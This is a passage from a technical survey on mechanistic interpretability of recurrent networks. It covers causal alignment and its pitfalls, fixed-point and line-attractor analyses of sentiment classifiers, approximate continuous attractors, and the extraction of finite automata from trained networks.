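| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

When they fixed the parameters that set how the scale changes with position, the onion intervention's accuracy dropped to 21 percent. They also checked that the search for subspaces can succeed in small networks. In 64-unit GRUs that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, subspaces for pairs of tokens worked 95 percent of the time.

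Ordinary probes also failed on the final states of the 64-unit networks. A linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1 percent of the time and a probe with a hidden layer 4 percent, while a probe that extracted the tokens one at a time recovered it 97 percent of the time. Someone who had tried only the first two might have concluded that the state no longer contained the sequence, although the network could still repeat it.

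The onion account is incomplete even for the small networks, because its interventions fail more often than the networks do. The interventions also work well on the largest networks, where each position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest this is because changing the scale can imitate gates closing. A good score for the onion intervention is therefore much stronger evidence in the small networks, where the alternatives fail. The researchers expect onion codes to help with recalling a sequence in forward or reverse order, but not with looking up arbitrary positions, and they don't know whether models trained on realistic tasks use them.

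### When the map does the work

If some codes are non-linear, it seems natural to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the map, one can align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The number of possible inputs is finite or countable.
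- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Suppose, for example, that a network reads two bits, a and b, stores each in its own unit, and outputs a. Someone claims that it actually stores b and v, the exclusive-or of a and b, and computes its output as the exclusive-or of v and b. This algorithm always gives the right output, because taking the exclusive-or of a with b twice gives back a.

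To align the network with the algorithm, let φ turn each state (a, b) into (v, b). The base (1, 1) has v = 0 and the source (1, 0) has v = 1. Copying the source's v into the base gives (1, 1) in the new coordinates, which φ⁻¹ turns into the state (0, 1), so the network outputs 0. The algorithm also outputs 0, since the exclusive-or of 1 and 1 is 0. The outputs match for all 16 pairs of base and source. But the network only copies a unit to its output, and the exclusive-or is computed entirely by φ and φ⁻¹.

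The theorem generalises this trick. If every input puts the network in a different state, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the state, and its inverse can select a state that makes the network give whatever output the algorithm requires.

The problem is smaller for recurrent networks that discard information. The accumulator is in the same state after (+1, −1) as after (0, 0), so no map from its state can recover the number of nonzero inputs. Each sequence of four inputs leaves the register in a different state, so any property of the sequence can be recovered from that state by some map.

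Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on Pythia language models, which are transformers. The models' task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The most flexible maps reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a different task, trained maps reached over 80 percent in a small feedforward network with random weights. The problem therefore extends to networks that don't meet the theorem's last assumption.

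### Several explanations of one network

Rival explanations can arise even without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation of a network's behaviour, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed the exclusive-or of two bits.

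They tried to explain it in two ways. First, they proposed an algorithm and searched for groups of units that held its variables. They tested only two algorithms, and each fitted perfectly in several places. Second, they looked for a circuit, a part of the network that by itself reproduces the network's output, and then interpreted its units as logic gates. They found many perfect circuits, and more than one consistent interpretation of a given circuit. They found all of this in a single trained network, before considering how separately trained ones might differ.

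Several algorithms can compute exclusive-or. One checks that at least one bit is 1 and that not both are, and another checks whether only the first bit is 1 or only the second is. Surprisingly, one small network can pass the tests for more than one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but differ in the algorithm or location.

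They don't insist on a single explanation. One could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets someone control it, set stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. If two descriptions of a GRU both work, an engineer who wants to change when it stops counting may be able to use either, but someone who wants to know how it counts needs a reason to choose between them.

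### Which maps to allow

Restricting the map removes many false alignments. Rotations separated the up-down program from the up-up program in the GRUs with different tokens. No linear map could perform the exclusive-or trick, because no threshold on a weighted sum of bits can give their exclusive-or. But a restriction is also an assumption about how the network stores information, and a researcher who allowed only linear maps would have missed the onion codes. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. The onion study suggests a partial solution. The researchers based the specific form of their non-linear intervention on how they saw the gates close, and they compared it with alternatives that could have succeeded. No similar evidence from inside the network supports the exclusive-or map.

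Testing the map on new inputs also helps. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Their trained maps still did well on untrained models, even on test pairs held out from training. In a recurrent network, a harder test is to train the map on short sequences and apply it to longer ones. For example, a map that reads the running sum from the register by adding up its units would pass on sequences of up to four inputs but fail on some sequences of five. This test can't detect every false alignment. The exclusive-or map works on all four states the network can be in, so no new input could make it fail.

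Another reply is to prefer simpler maps, and to report how accuracy rises as the map becomes more complex. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a map with eight layers gave nearly perfect alignment at every stage of training, including before training began. A linear map did so only once the model was fully trained. Only the linear map's success therefore reflects something the model learned, which is why an untrained copy of the network is a useful baseline. But researchers have not agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity, and Sutter and colleagues point out that an earlier debate about the same question for probes ended without an answer.

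Recurrence makes a further demand possible, because the network applies the same update rule at every step. If A is the rule by which the algorithm updates its variables, a single map should satisfy

φ(F(h, x)) = A(φ(h), x)

for every state h that the network reaches and every input x. In words, updating the network and then translating its state should give the same result as translating first and then updating the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues require a similar consistency between the parts of a network. A map that must satisfy this at every step has less room to do the algorithm's work itself.

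More than one description can still satisfy the equation. In the counting network, the two counts satisfy it, and so do their difference and total. These two descriptions don't conflict, because each can be calculated from the other.

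## Explaining memory as the dynamics of the hidden state

One way to describe a network from step to step is to work out where its update rule moves the hidden state. Mathematicians call any rule that repeatedly turns one state into the next a dynamical system. In a dynamical explanation of memory, the network retains information because its update rule leaves certain hidden states nearly unchanged, and inputs move it from one such state to another.

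### Finding the states that stay put

A fixed point is a state h* that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input is constant, so that F(h*, x) = h*. It is stable if all nearby states move towards it, and unstable if some move away.

A single tanh unit can show how fixed points store information. Suppose the unit follows the rule h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t). With no input, it has stable fixed points at about 0.96 and −0.96, so it can hold one bit indefinitely. An unstable fixed point at 0 forms the boundary between them. If the unit is at 0.96 and receives an input of −1 for one step, it drops to 0.72 and then climbs back to 0.96. An input of −2 takes it just past 0, and it then settles at −0.96. If the weight were 0.5 instead of 2, the only fixed point would be a stable one at 0, and the unit would lose the bit as its state decayed to 0.

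In a network with hundreds of units, fixed points are harder to find. Running the network until it settles finds only the stable ones. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, search for all kinds by minimising a measure of speed:

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

The difference F(h, x) − h is how far the state moves in one step, so q is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state moves slowly. (Sussillo and Barak studied networks in continuous time, where the rule gives the rate of change directly, but the idea is the same.) The method has four steps:

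1. Run the trained network on typical inputs and record the states it visits.
2. Starting from many of these states, adjust h numerically to make q as small as possible.
3. Keep the states where q is practically zero as fixed points, and those where it is merely small as slow points.
4. Near each of these, replace the update rule with a linear approximation and examine how it moves the state.

They tested the fixed-point search on a network of 1,000 units with three input channels and three outputs. Each output had to show the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other channels, so the network had to remember one of eight combinations of signs. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination. Sixteen were saddles that attract the network's state along every direction but one and push it away along that one. The other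 two each had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

To check that the saddles matter, Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the strength of one pulse. With each increase, the state came closer to a saddle before falling back, until the pulse was strong enough to carry it over to the new memory. The saddle therefore plays the same role as the unstable point at 0 in the tanh unit.

Slow points matter because a network may not need true fixed points. Another network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, which requires storing two continuous values. It had only two fixed points but also a sheet of slow points, and the state's position on the sheet stored the two values. The state drifted across the sheet, but very slowly. Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds to show the drift, while a normal trial took about 30 seconds.

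### Eigenvalues and the length of a memory

Let Δh be a small displacement of the state from a fixed point. The linear approximation is

Δh_t ≈ J Δh_{t-1} + K x_t

The matrix J contains the rate at which each unit's next value changes with each unit's current value, and K contains the same for the inputs. An eigenvector of J is a direction in which J only rescales a displacement, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue λ. After t steps without input, a displacement in that direction is λ^t times its original size. (Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which add a rotation.)

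To turn an eigenvalue into a duration, write the same decay as an exponential with time constant τ:

|λ|^t = e^{−t/τ}

Taking logarithms gives ln|λ| = −1/τ, so τ = |1/ln|λ||. After τ steps, about 37 percent of the displacement is left. The last column of the table uses 175 steps because that is about the average length of the reviews in the main case below.

| Eigenvalue | Time constant in steps | Left after 10 steps | Left after 175 steps |
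|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% | practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% | 17% |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 99% | 84% |
| 1 | infinite | 100% | 100% |

The halver's unit has an eigenvalue of 0.5, and the accumulator's has one of 1. Small differences near 1 have large effects on memory, so a network with an eigenvalue of 0.99 forgets much faster than one with an eigenvalue of 0.999.

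Each eigenvalue comes with two vectors, which answer different questions. Take a network with two units, a and b, that follows these rules when there is no input:

a_t = a_{t-1} + b_{t-1}  
b_t = 0.5 b_{t-1}

One of its eigenvalues is 1. If something raises a by 1, the change stays in a. If something raises b by 1, the state goes from (0, 1) to (1, 0.5) to (1.5, 0.25) and approaches (2, 0), so the change ends up entirely in a, at twice its original size. The right eigenvector, (1, 0), gives the direction in which the network stores the memory. The left eigenvector, (1, 2), gives how much a change in each unit contributes to it. A change of (2, −1) contributes 2 − 2 = 0, so it fades completely, although at first it alters a by 2. Someone who looked only for the unit that holds the memory would find a, but would miss that changes to b have twice the lasting effect.

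Eigenvalues describe how displacements fade in the long run, and they can mislead about short memories. With no input, the register has a single fixed point, (0, 0, 0, 0), and all its eigenvalues are 0. The formula therefore gives a time constant of zero, yet the register preserves the last four inputs perfectly. It moves each input from unit to unit until the input is forgotten, and the eigenvalues capture only the eventual forgetting.

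### A line of fixed points for sentiment

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that read a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. They trained plain networks, LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate networks (a simpler gated design) on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp.

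They first checked how much of its state space the LSTM uses. Over 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90 percent of the variance in the hidden state, while the states of untrained networks spread over many more. When they started the LSTM from states it had visited and gave it no input, its state nearly stopped moving within a few steps. Minimising q produced about 500 approximate fixed points. These lay along a curve aligned with the readout weights, so a state's position along the curve largely determined the network's prediction.

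A line attractor is a line of fixed points that attracts nearby states. Inputs can push the state along this line, and nothing pulls it back. According to *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023), this is why continuous attractors retain such shifts, whereas an ordinary stable fixed point erases every small displacement.

The eigenvalues near the fixed points are consistent with this explanation. The slowest mode (a direction together with its eigenvalue) had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. After 175 words, the average length of a review, 84 percent of a change in the hidden state along the slowest mode remains, compared with 17 percent along the next two. Changes along the other modes faded faster. The first sentence of a review can therefore still influence the classification at the end.

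The left eigenvector of the slowest mode shows which words have a lasting effect on the LSTM's state. Positive words such as "great" and negative words had large effects along it, with opposite signs, and neutral words had almost none. The right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points. So a word like "delicious" pushes the state along the line towards the positive end, and the state stays there until another evaluative word moves it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly count positive and negative words.

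To test the linear approximation, Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave it the LSTM's true state at each step and had it predict the next one, using the nearest fixed point. The typical error was about 10 percent of the size of the next state. But most words barely move the state, so a model that always predicted no change might also have a small error. When the linear model instead ran on its own predictions through whole reviews, it classified them much less accurately than the LSTM. They attribute this to small errors that accumulate, which is to be expected because a line attractor preserves errors along the line, as the accumulator does. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 percent worse than the LSTM, so the task requires little more than linear counting.

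The accuracies, in percent, also show how well a model can perform by counting words alone. The bag-of-words model adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Plain network | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update-gate network | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
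| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

The bag-of-words model beat all four networks on IMDB, but the three gated networks beat it by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points on Yelp. A line attractor that only adds up words cannot explain their advantage on Yelp, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the gated networks also handled phrases such as "not bad".

### What "not" does to the state

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) confirmed in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* that word order matters. Shuffling the words of the Yelp reviews lowered a GRU's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model.

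They first trained networks on an artificial language in which "extremely" doubled the value of the next word and "not" reversed the values of the next four. "Good" and "bad" moved the state along the line attractor, but "extremely" and "not" pushed it off the line. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not", as long as each word's effect was supposed to last. During those steps, the network responded differently to incoming words.

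The Yelp GRU works in a similar way. To a good approximation, one can write the effect of a word on the prediction as

effect = v + d · u

Here v is the word's ordinary effect, d is how far the state is from the line, and u is how much that distance changes the effect of this particular word. Suppose "good" has v = 1 and u = −2, and "not" sets d to 1. Then "good" in "not good" contributes 1 − 2 = −1. The reversal gradually fades as the state returns to the line. If d decays with a time constant of 4.3 words, it is about 0.79 one word later, and "good" in "not a good" contributes about −0.6.

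Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched the 10,000 most common words for ones that change the GRU's response to later words. They found the expected "not", "never" and "very", but also "zero" and "five", which matter in front of "stars". A plane accounted for 96.2 percent of the variance in the displacements that these words caused, and the average time constants in its two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 words. With three terms of the form d · u, the formula reproduced 98 percent of the variation in how the GRU responded to its inputs.

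These directions were not among the two in which the GRU's state varied most, so someone who studied only those two would have found the line but missed the mechanism for negation.

An intervention supports the account. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the state's component in this plane at every step, the GRU stopped handling modifiers but continued to add up positive and negative words. They also found that the GRU starts each review in a state that lies off the line and, like the word "extremely", strengthens the first words. Moving the starting state out of the plane made the GRU classify 68 fewer test reviews correctly, while doing the same with a random plane made no difference.

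Finally, they built what they had learned into a simpler model, a bag of words with extra weights that switch on after a modifier and then fade, and similar weights for the beginning and end of a review. These weights raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.57 to 95.63 percent, closing about 90 percent of the gap to the GRU's 95.84 percent. This is good evidence that the account contains nearly everything useful that the GRU does on this task. It is weaker evidence about how the GRU does it, because a different mechanism could reach the same accuracy. The removal experiment is more informative about the mechanism.

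### Switching driven by noise

Fixed points explain less when a network's activity takes place far from them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained plain networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which switch at random between a few hidden states and produce outputs with different probabilities in each. Their simplest model has two states, one that nearly always outputs 1 and one that nearly always outputs 3, with a 5 percent chance of switching at each step. The network receives only random noise and has to produce sequences with the same statistics.

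Torre and colleagues found that the trained network had a single fixed point. The state always ended up there without noise, but with noise it travelled around a closed loop that passed through two slow regions, one for each common output. The loop grew wider as the variance of the noise increased. One might have expected the network to have two stable fixed points instead, like the tanh unit, and to switch between them when the noise was strong enough.

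Linearising around the single fixed point explained little of this, so they mapped the loop by the average number of steps the network took, starting from each place, to change its most likely output. In the slow regions this took more than eight steps, and small differences in the noise sent the state on different paths. The state then entered "kick zones", where the change took two to eight steps. After these it moved quickly to the other slow region, almost regardless of the noise.

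Torre and colleagues then traced the switching to particular units and weights. In a network with 150 units, two groups of three "kick neurons" start the transitions, one group for each direction. A kick neuron is silent in a slow region because its total input is far below zero. In the kick zone its input is close to zero, so a little noise can switch it on. The three neurons in a group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulate the noise over time, and each excites one group of kick neurons and inhibits the other.

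Silencing the kick neurons or cutting off the noise to the population that drives them trapped the state in its current slow region. Doubling the activity of the kick neurons made the state overshoot the other region. The same manipulations on other neurons left the switching intact. The study goes further than the sentiment studies because it connects the movement of the state to the weights that cause it.

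It is less clear how closely the network imitates the original process. A hidden Markov model is no more likely to switch after 30 steps in a state than after three. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as nearly periodic, which would make the time between switches too regular. Three of their four measures of success depend only on single outputs or pairs of neighbouring outputs, so only the fourth, which compares whole sequences, might detect this.

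### Exact lines are fragile

A perfect line attractor requires an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and almost any change to the weights destroys it. The accumulator keeps 100 percent of its old value, so with no input every value is a fixed point. If it kept 99.9 or 100.1 percent, the only fixed point would be 0, and stored values would eventually fade in the first case and grow without limit in the second. Training adjusts weights in small, noisy steps, so it will practically never reach exactly 1, which may seem to rule out a line attractor as the right explanation of any trained network.

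Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, reply that an approximate attractor is good enough for any task of limited length. After 100 steps, the accumulator that keeps 99.9 percent per step still retains 90 percent of a stored value. They also use a theorem from dynamical systems theory to show that this example is typical. If a line or ring of fixed points is bounded and attracts nearby states strongly enough, a small change to the update rule leaves a slightly shifted line or ring in its place. The state still moves quickly onto this slow manifold and then drifts slowly along it.

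Averaged over all stored values, the error that drift causes after time t is at most t times the fastest speed on the manifold. If that speed is a thousandth of a unit per step, the average error after 256 steps is at most about a quarter of a unit. Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse, that a change to the rule no larger than this speed would turn the slow manifold into an exact attractor, so the speed measures how far the network is from having one.

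They trained plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs to remember an angle, with 64, 128 or 256 units and with noise added to the hidden state. All the solutions had a slow ring. On most rings, stable fixed points alternated with saddles, and their number varied widely between networks. These differences hardly mattered over the 256 steps used in training, but determined what happened later. With eight evenly spaced stable points, for example, a stored angle ends up at most 22.5 degrees from where it began. If the state instead keeps moving around the ring, the network eventually loses the angle altogether.

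The line attractor in the sentiment LSTM is approximate in the same way. Its slowest mode fades over about 1,000 words, slow enough for 175-word reviews but not for a novel. An explanation that calls it a line attractor should therefore also give the time constant.

Architecture can bring a network closer to the ideal. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026), networks that scale each unit's activity according to the activity of other units learned rings with top speeds of about 0.001 to 0.0001, across different network sizes and random starting weights.

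Ságodi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule out good solutions that are far from a continuous attractor. They trained with noise, which favours states that return to the manifold, and allowed only a linear readout, which excludes some memories based on oscillation. The register is another exception because it stores its inputs for four steps without any slow direction.

### Whether separately trained networks agree

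If every network trained on a task had its own mechanism, explaining one would do little to explain the others. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They varied the architecture, the activation function, the number of units, the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and the random starting weights.

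They first compared the networks' activity by measuring how well a linear transformation could match one network's responses to another's. On this measure, networks differed systematically by architecture and activation function. A trained network could resemble an untrained one more closely than it resembled a trained network with a different activation function.

The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. On the task with three channels of pulses, networks of all architectures had eight stable points, with saddles directing the state between them. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the comparison required networks to have the same number of fixed points, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the less than 10 percent of networks that differed from the most common number. On a task that required adding up noisy inputs, all architectures used approximate line attractors,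 but plain networks added the inputs with a single mode, while gated networks used many.

How similar two networks are depends on whether one compares their dynamics or their weights. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 3,400 networks on four tasks and found that harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. Training that changed the networks' internal features more strongly had the same effect. An explanation of the dynamics may therefore apply to a new network even when an explanation of the individual weights doesn't.

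Other studies found more variety in the dynamics themselves. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures for one task, and recommends repeating an analysis over independent training runs to separate robust features from those specific to one run.

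*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method for training networks to solve the same task in different ways. It penalises each new network if a linear model can predict its activity from that of the networks trained before it. The resulting networks solved standard tasks by keeping information in patterns of activity that changed over time, somewhat like the register, rather than in stable fixed points or slow manifolds. They sometimes did better than ordinary networks under difficult conditions outside their training. The tasks therefore don't require attractors, which seem to be common partly because ordinary training favours them.

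### Explaining or only describing

Philosophers disagree about whether a dynamical model explains a system or only describes how it behaves. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that such a model explains a system only if its variables correspond to parts or features of the mechanism and its equations correspond to causal relations among them. One of their examples is a model that correctly predicts that when people wag both index fingers faster and faster, the fingers will switch from moving alternately to moving together. But the model's main variable is the relation between the two fingers' movements, so it leaves out whatever in the body causes the switch.

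Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, defends dynamical explanation using neurons that differ in their molecules but respond to stimulation in the same way. Mathematicians can reduce detailed models of these neurons to one simple model, and the reduction shows which details make no difference. Ross argues that this explains why the neurons behave alike, and that listing each neuron's molecules would not. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations*, argues that some models can explain why a neural system performs a certain computation without describing the mechanism, by showing that the computation is an efficient way to process information.

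The sentiment LSTM meets more of Kaplan and Craver's requirement than the finger model does. Position along the line is a weighted combination of the values of the network's units, not a feature of its behaviour. The rules for how it changes come from J and K, which can be calculated from the trained weights. Saying that the prediction rises with positive words and falls with negative ones would only describe the network, because the same would be true of any network that counts words. The line attractor also explains why the count lasts to the end of the review, and it implies that the network would lose the count in a much longer one.

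An interchange intervention could fill a remaining gap in the evidence by copying the position along the line from one review into another, halfway through, and leaving the rest of the state unchanged. If the line stores the count, the final prediction should shift by about the difference between the two positions. For the effects of "not" and "extremely", Maheswaranathan and Sussillo intervened on the state, so that part of the account has stronger causal support.

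Ross's argument also applies to the sentiment networks, but less directly. LSTMs and GRUs have different equations, and a complete account of the gates in one would not explain why the other also has a line attractor. But Ross's case has a mathematical derivation that covers a whole class of neurons, while the similarity among the sentiment networks is an observation about the best network for each combination of architecture and dataset. The plain network trained on Yelp is an exception, because it also showed an unstable oscillation. The theorem that Ságodi and colleagues use is closer to what Ross has in mind, because it shows that the slow manifold follows from stated conditions, whatever the network is made of. Ságodi and colleagues call the approximate attractor an "ideal pattern", a term from Chirimuuta.

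The dynamical account explains why the LSTM is still influenced by the first sentence of a review when it reaches the end. An engineer who wanted to shorten that memory without harming anything else would also need to know how the weights and gates keep the eigenvalue near 1. Torre and colleagues gave that kind of explanation for their networks by tracing the switching to six kick neurons and the populations that drive them.

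## Explaining the network as an automaton or a program

A description of how the hidden state moves suits a memory that can take any value along a line. Other tasks need only a few distinct memories. Sussillo and Barak's network, for example, stored eight combinations of signs at eight stable fixed points. For these tasks one can try a simpler description called a finite automaton, which is a list of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. Researchers have extracted automata from recurrent networks since the early 1990s. Barez and colleagues count that work as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, although it is older than the term.

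### Two automata, and a task that has none

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, a table of transitions and an output for each state. The parity task is to decide whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. An automaton can do this with two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches states when it reads a 1, stays in the same state when it reads a 0, and outputs "yes" in "odd".

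To report the last nonzero input in a sequence of −1s, 0s and +1s, an automaton needs three states.

| State | Output | Next state after −1 | After 0 | After +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | none so far | Minus | None | Plus |
| Minus | −1 | Minus | Minus | Plus |
| Plus | +1 | Minus | Plus | Plus |

The halver, the one-unit network whose sign tracks the last nonzero input, outputs only yes or no. "None" and "minus" can therefore share a state, because both give the output no, and any further inputs lead to the same outputs from either one. Minimising an automaton means merging all such pairs, which leaves the smallest automaton with the same behaviour.

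No finite automaton can do what the accumulator does. The accumulator answers yes after three +1s and after five, but three −1s then bring the sum to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the answers differ. The same argument separates any two positive sums, so each needs its own state. The task requires a counter, a variable that can hold any whole number. If sequences stop at four inputs, the sum has only nine possible values and a finite automaton is enough. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, point out that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can process, so a finite automaton won't describe every network.

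### Extracting an automaton from a network

Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted complete automata from trained networks. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain the method and test how good the results are. It has five steps:

1. Divide the range of each unit into q equal intervals. This cuts the state space of N units into q^N boxes.
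2. Start from the network's initial state, give it each possible input, and record which box the new hidden state falls into.
3. Make each newly reached box a state of the automaton. Continue from the hidden state that entered it first, and ignore any that arrive later.
4. Stop when no input leads to a new box. The network's answer for the first hidden state in a box becomes the answer for the whole box.
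5. Minimise the automaton and compare its answers with the network's on the training sequences.

The result can depend on q. The halver's value always stays between −2 and 2. With two intervals that meet at zero, and zero itself in the lower one, the method produces the correct two-state automaton. With three intervals, which meet at −⅔ and ⅔, it produces this one:

| Interval | First value to enter | Answer | Next after −1 | After 0 | After +1 |
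|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (start) | 0 | no | Low | Middle | High |
| Low | −1 | no | Low | Middle | Middle |
| High | 1 | yes | Middle | Middle | High |

On (+1, 0) this automaton moves to "high" and then back to "middle", so it answers no. The halver ends at 0.5 and answers yes. The middle interval groups 0.5 with 0, although the halver answers differently for the two values.

For each size of training set, Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks with eight units on a language that a ten-state automaton recognises. They extracted automata with q from 2 to 10. Several automata from the same network often classified the whole training set correctly but disagreed on other strings, so Omlin and Giles recommended taking the smallest of these automata. The table gives average error rates, in percent, on random strings of length 1,000.

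| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59 | 0.02 | 4.41 |
| 300 | 25.89 | 12.39 | 24.93 |
| 50 | 60.24 | 41.70 | 40.97 |

With 1,000 training strings, the smallest automaton was nearly perfect and far more accurate than the networks it came from. This is useful for learning the language but a problem for explaining the network, because the automaton and the network must disagree on more than 4 percent of these strings. Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors to internal states that become less stable as strings get longer. The automaton describes what the network would do if its states remained stable.

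### Whether the observer creates the automaton

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen raised two objections to this kind of extraction. Both start from defining a state by its future outputs, as automata theory and control theory do. Nothing guarantees that two hidden states in the same box will always lead to the same outputs.

One objection concerns chaotic networks, in which tiny differences between states grow exponentially. Kolen ran a three-unit network from 1,000 starting states inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the states lay on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. Two states in the same box will eventually end up in different boxes, however small the boxes are, even with identical inputs. The extracted automaton's transitions then appear random, although the network is deterministic.

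Kolen's other objection is that how an observer divides the state space can determine what kind of machine the system appears to be. For example, an observer might record the position of a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals. If the observer divides the circle in half, they write down a run of r's for the right side, then an almost equal run of l's for the left. Wheels with different speeds produce runs of every length, so describing them all takes a context-free grammar, which is more powerful than a finite automaton. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the same wheels produce three almost equal runs, which no context-free grammar can describe.

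The wheel is a weaker case against explanations of trained classifiers than it may seem, because it has no readout and the observer has to invent its outputs. A classifier has a readout and a set of possible inputs, and given these, Kolen's own definition determines which histories belong to the same state. The three-interval automaton for the halver is then wrong, as a single two-input test shows. The objection about chaos is harder to answer, because there may be no finite automaton that describes the network.

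Kolen also accepts that the network's dynamics may not matter to someone who discards the network after using it only to design an automaton. This fits the results of Omlin and Giles, whose best automata were useful partly because they didn't copy the networks' errors.

### Asking the network questions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, define the automaton's states by the network's answers instead of by boxes. They use L* (Angluin, 1987), an algorithm that learns an automaton by querying a teacher. The learner can ask whether a particular sequence is accepted (a membership query) or whether a proposed automaton is correct (an equivalence query). If the proposed automaton is incorrect, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

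On a network that computes parity, L* might first test the empty sequence, which the network rejects. The network also rejects 0 but accepts 1, so 1 must lead to a new state. It then accepts 10 and rejects 11, which matches the two states already found. L* now has a complete table and proposes the two-state automaton.

Running the network answers any membership query, but nobody can check a proposed automaton on every sequence. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the proposed automaton with a second one, built from groups of the network's hidden states. They begin with all hidden states in one group. When the two automata disagree about a sequence, running the network on it shows which one is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* receives the sequence as a counterexample. If the second automaton is wrong, they split a group. The search ends when the two automata agree or time runs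 out.

They tried this method on GRUs trained on the seven Tomita grammars, small languages of 0s and 1s that researchers often use as benchmarks. It extracted the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. It also recovered the exact automaton that defined the language in 36 of 54 further experiments, which used GRUs and LSTMs trained on random languages.

The counterexamples revealed faults that ordinary tests had missed. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses had classified 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples perfectly, but the search soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 400 seconds, the extraction still hadn't produced a good automaton for this network. At one point L* produced one with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training set was close to chance.

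Two networks learned to recognise balanced brackets, a task that requires counting the depth of nesting. Each new counterexample let L* handle one more level, and after 400 seconds its automata were correct down to depth eight. When the teacher sampled randomly for counterexamples instead, the automata reached only depths two and three. The search also found an unbalanced sequence that the GRU wrongly accepted.

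This method answers part of Kolen's objection about the observer. Every counterexample is a sequence on which the network's output differs from the proposed automaton's, so each state in the resulting automaton reflects a difference in the network's outputs. But Weiss and colleagues point out that a match between their two automata doesn't prove that the network matches them too. One of their LSTM experiments stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. A search limited to sequences of up to three inputs would also miss the difference between the halver and the unit that keeps 60 percent of its old value.

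### Whether hidden states cluster by meaning

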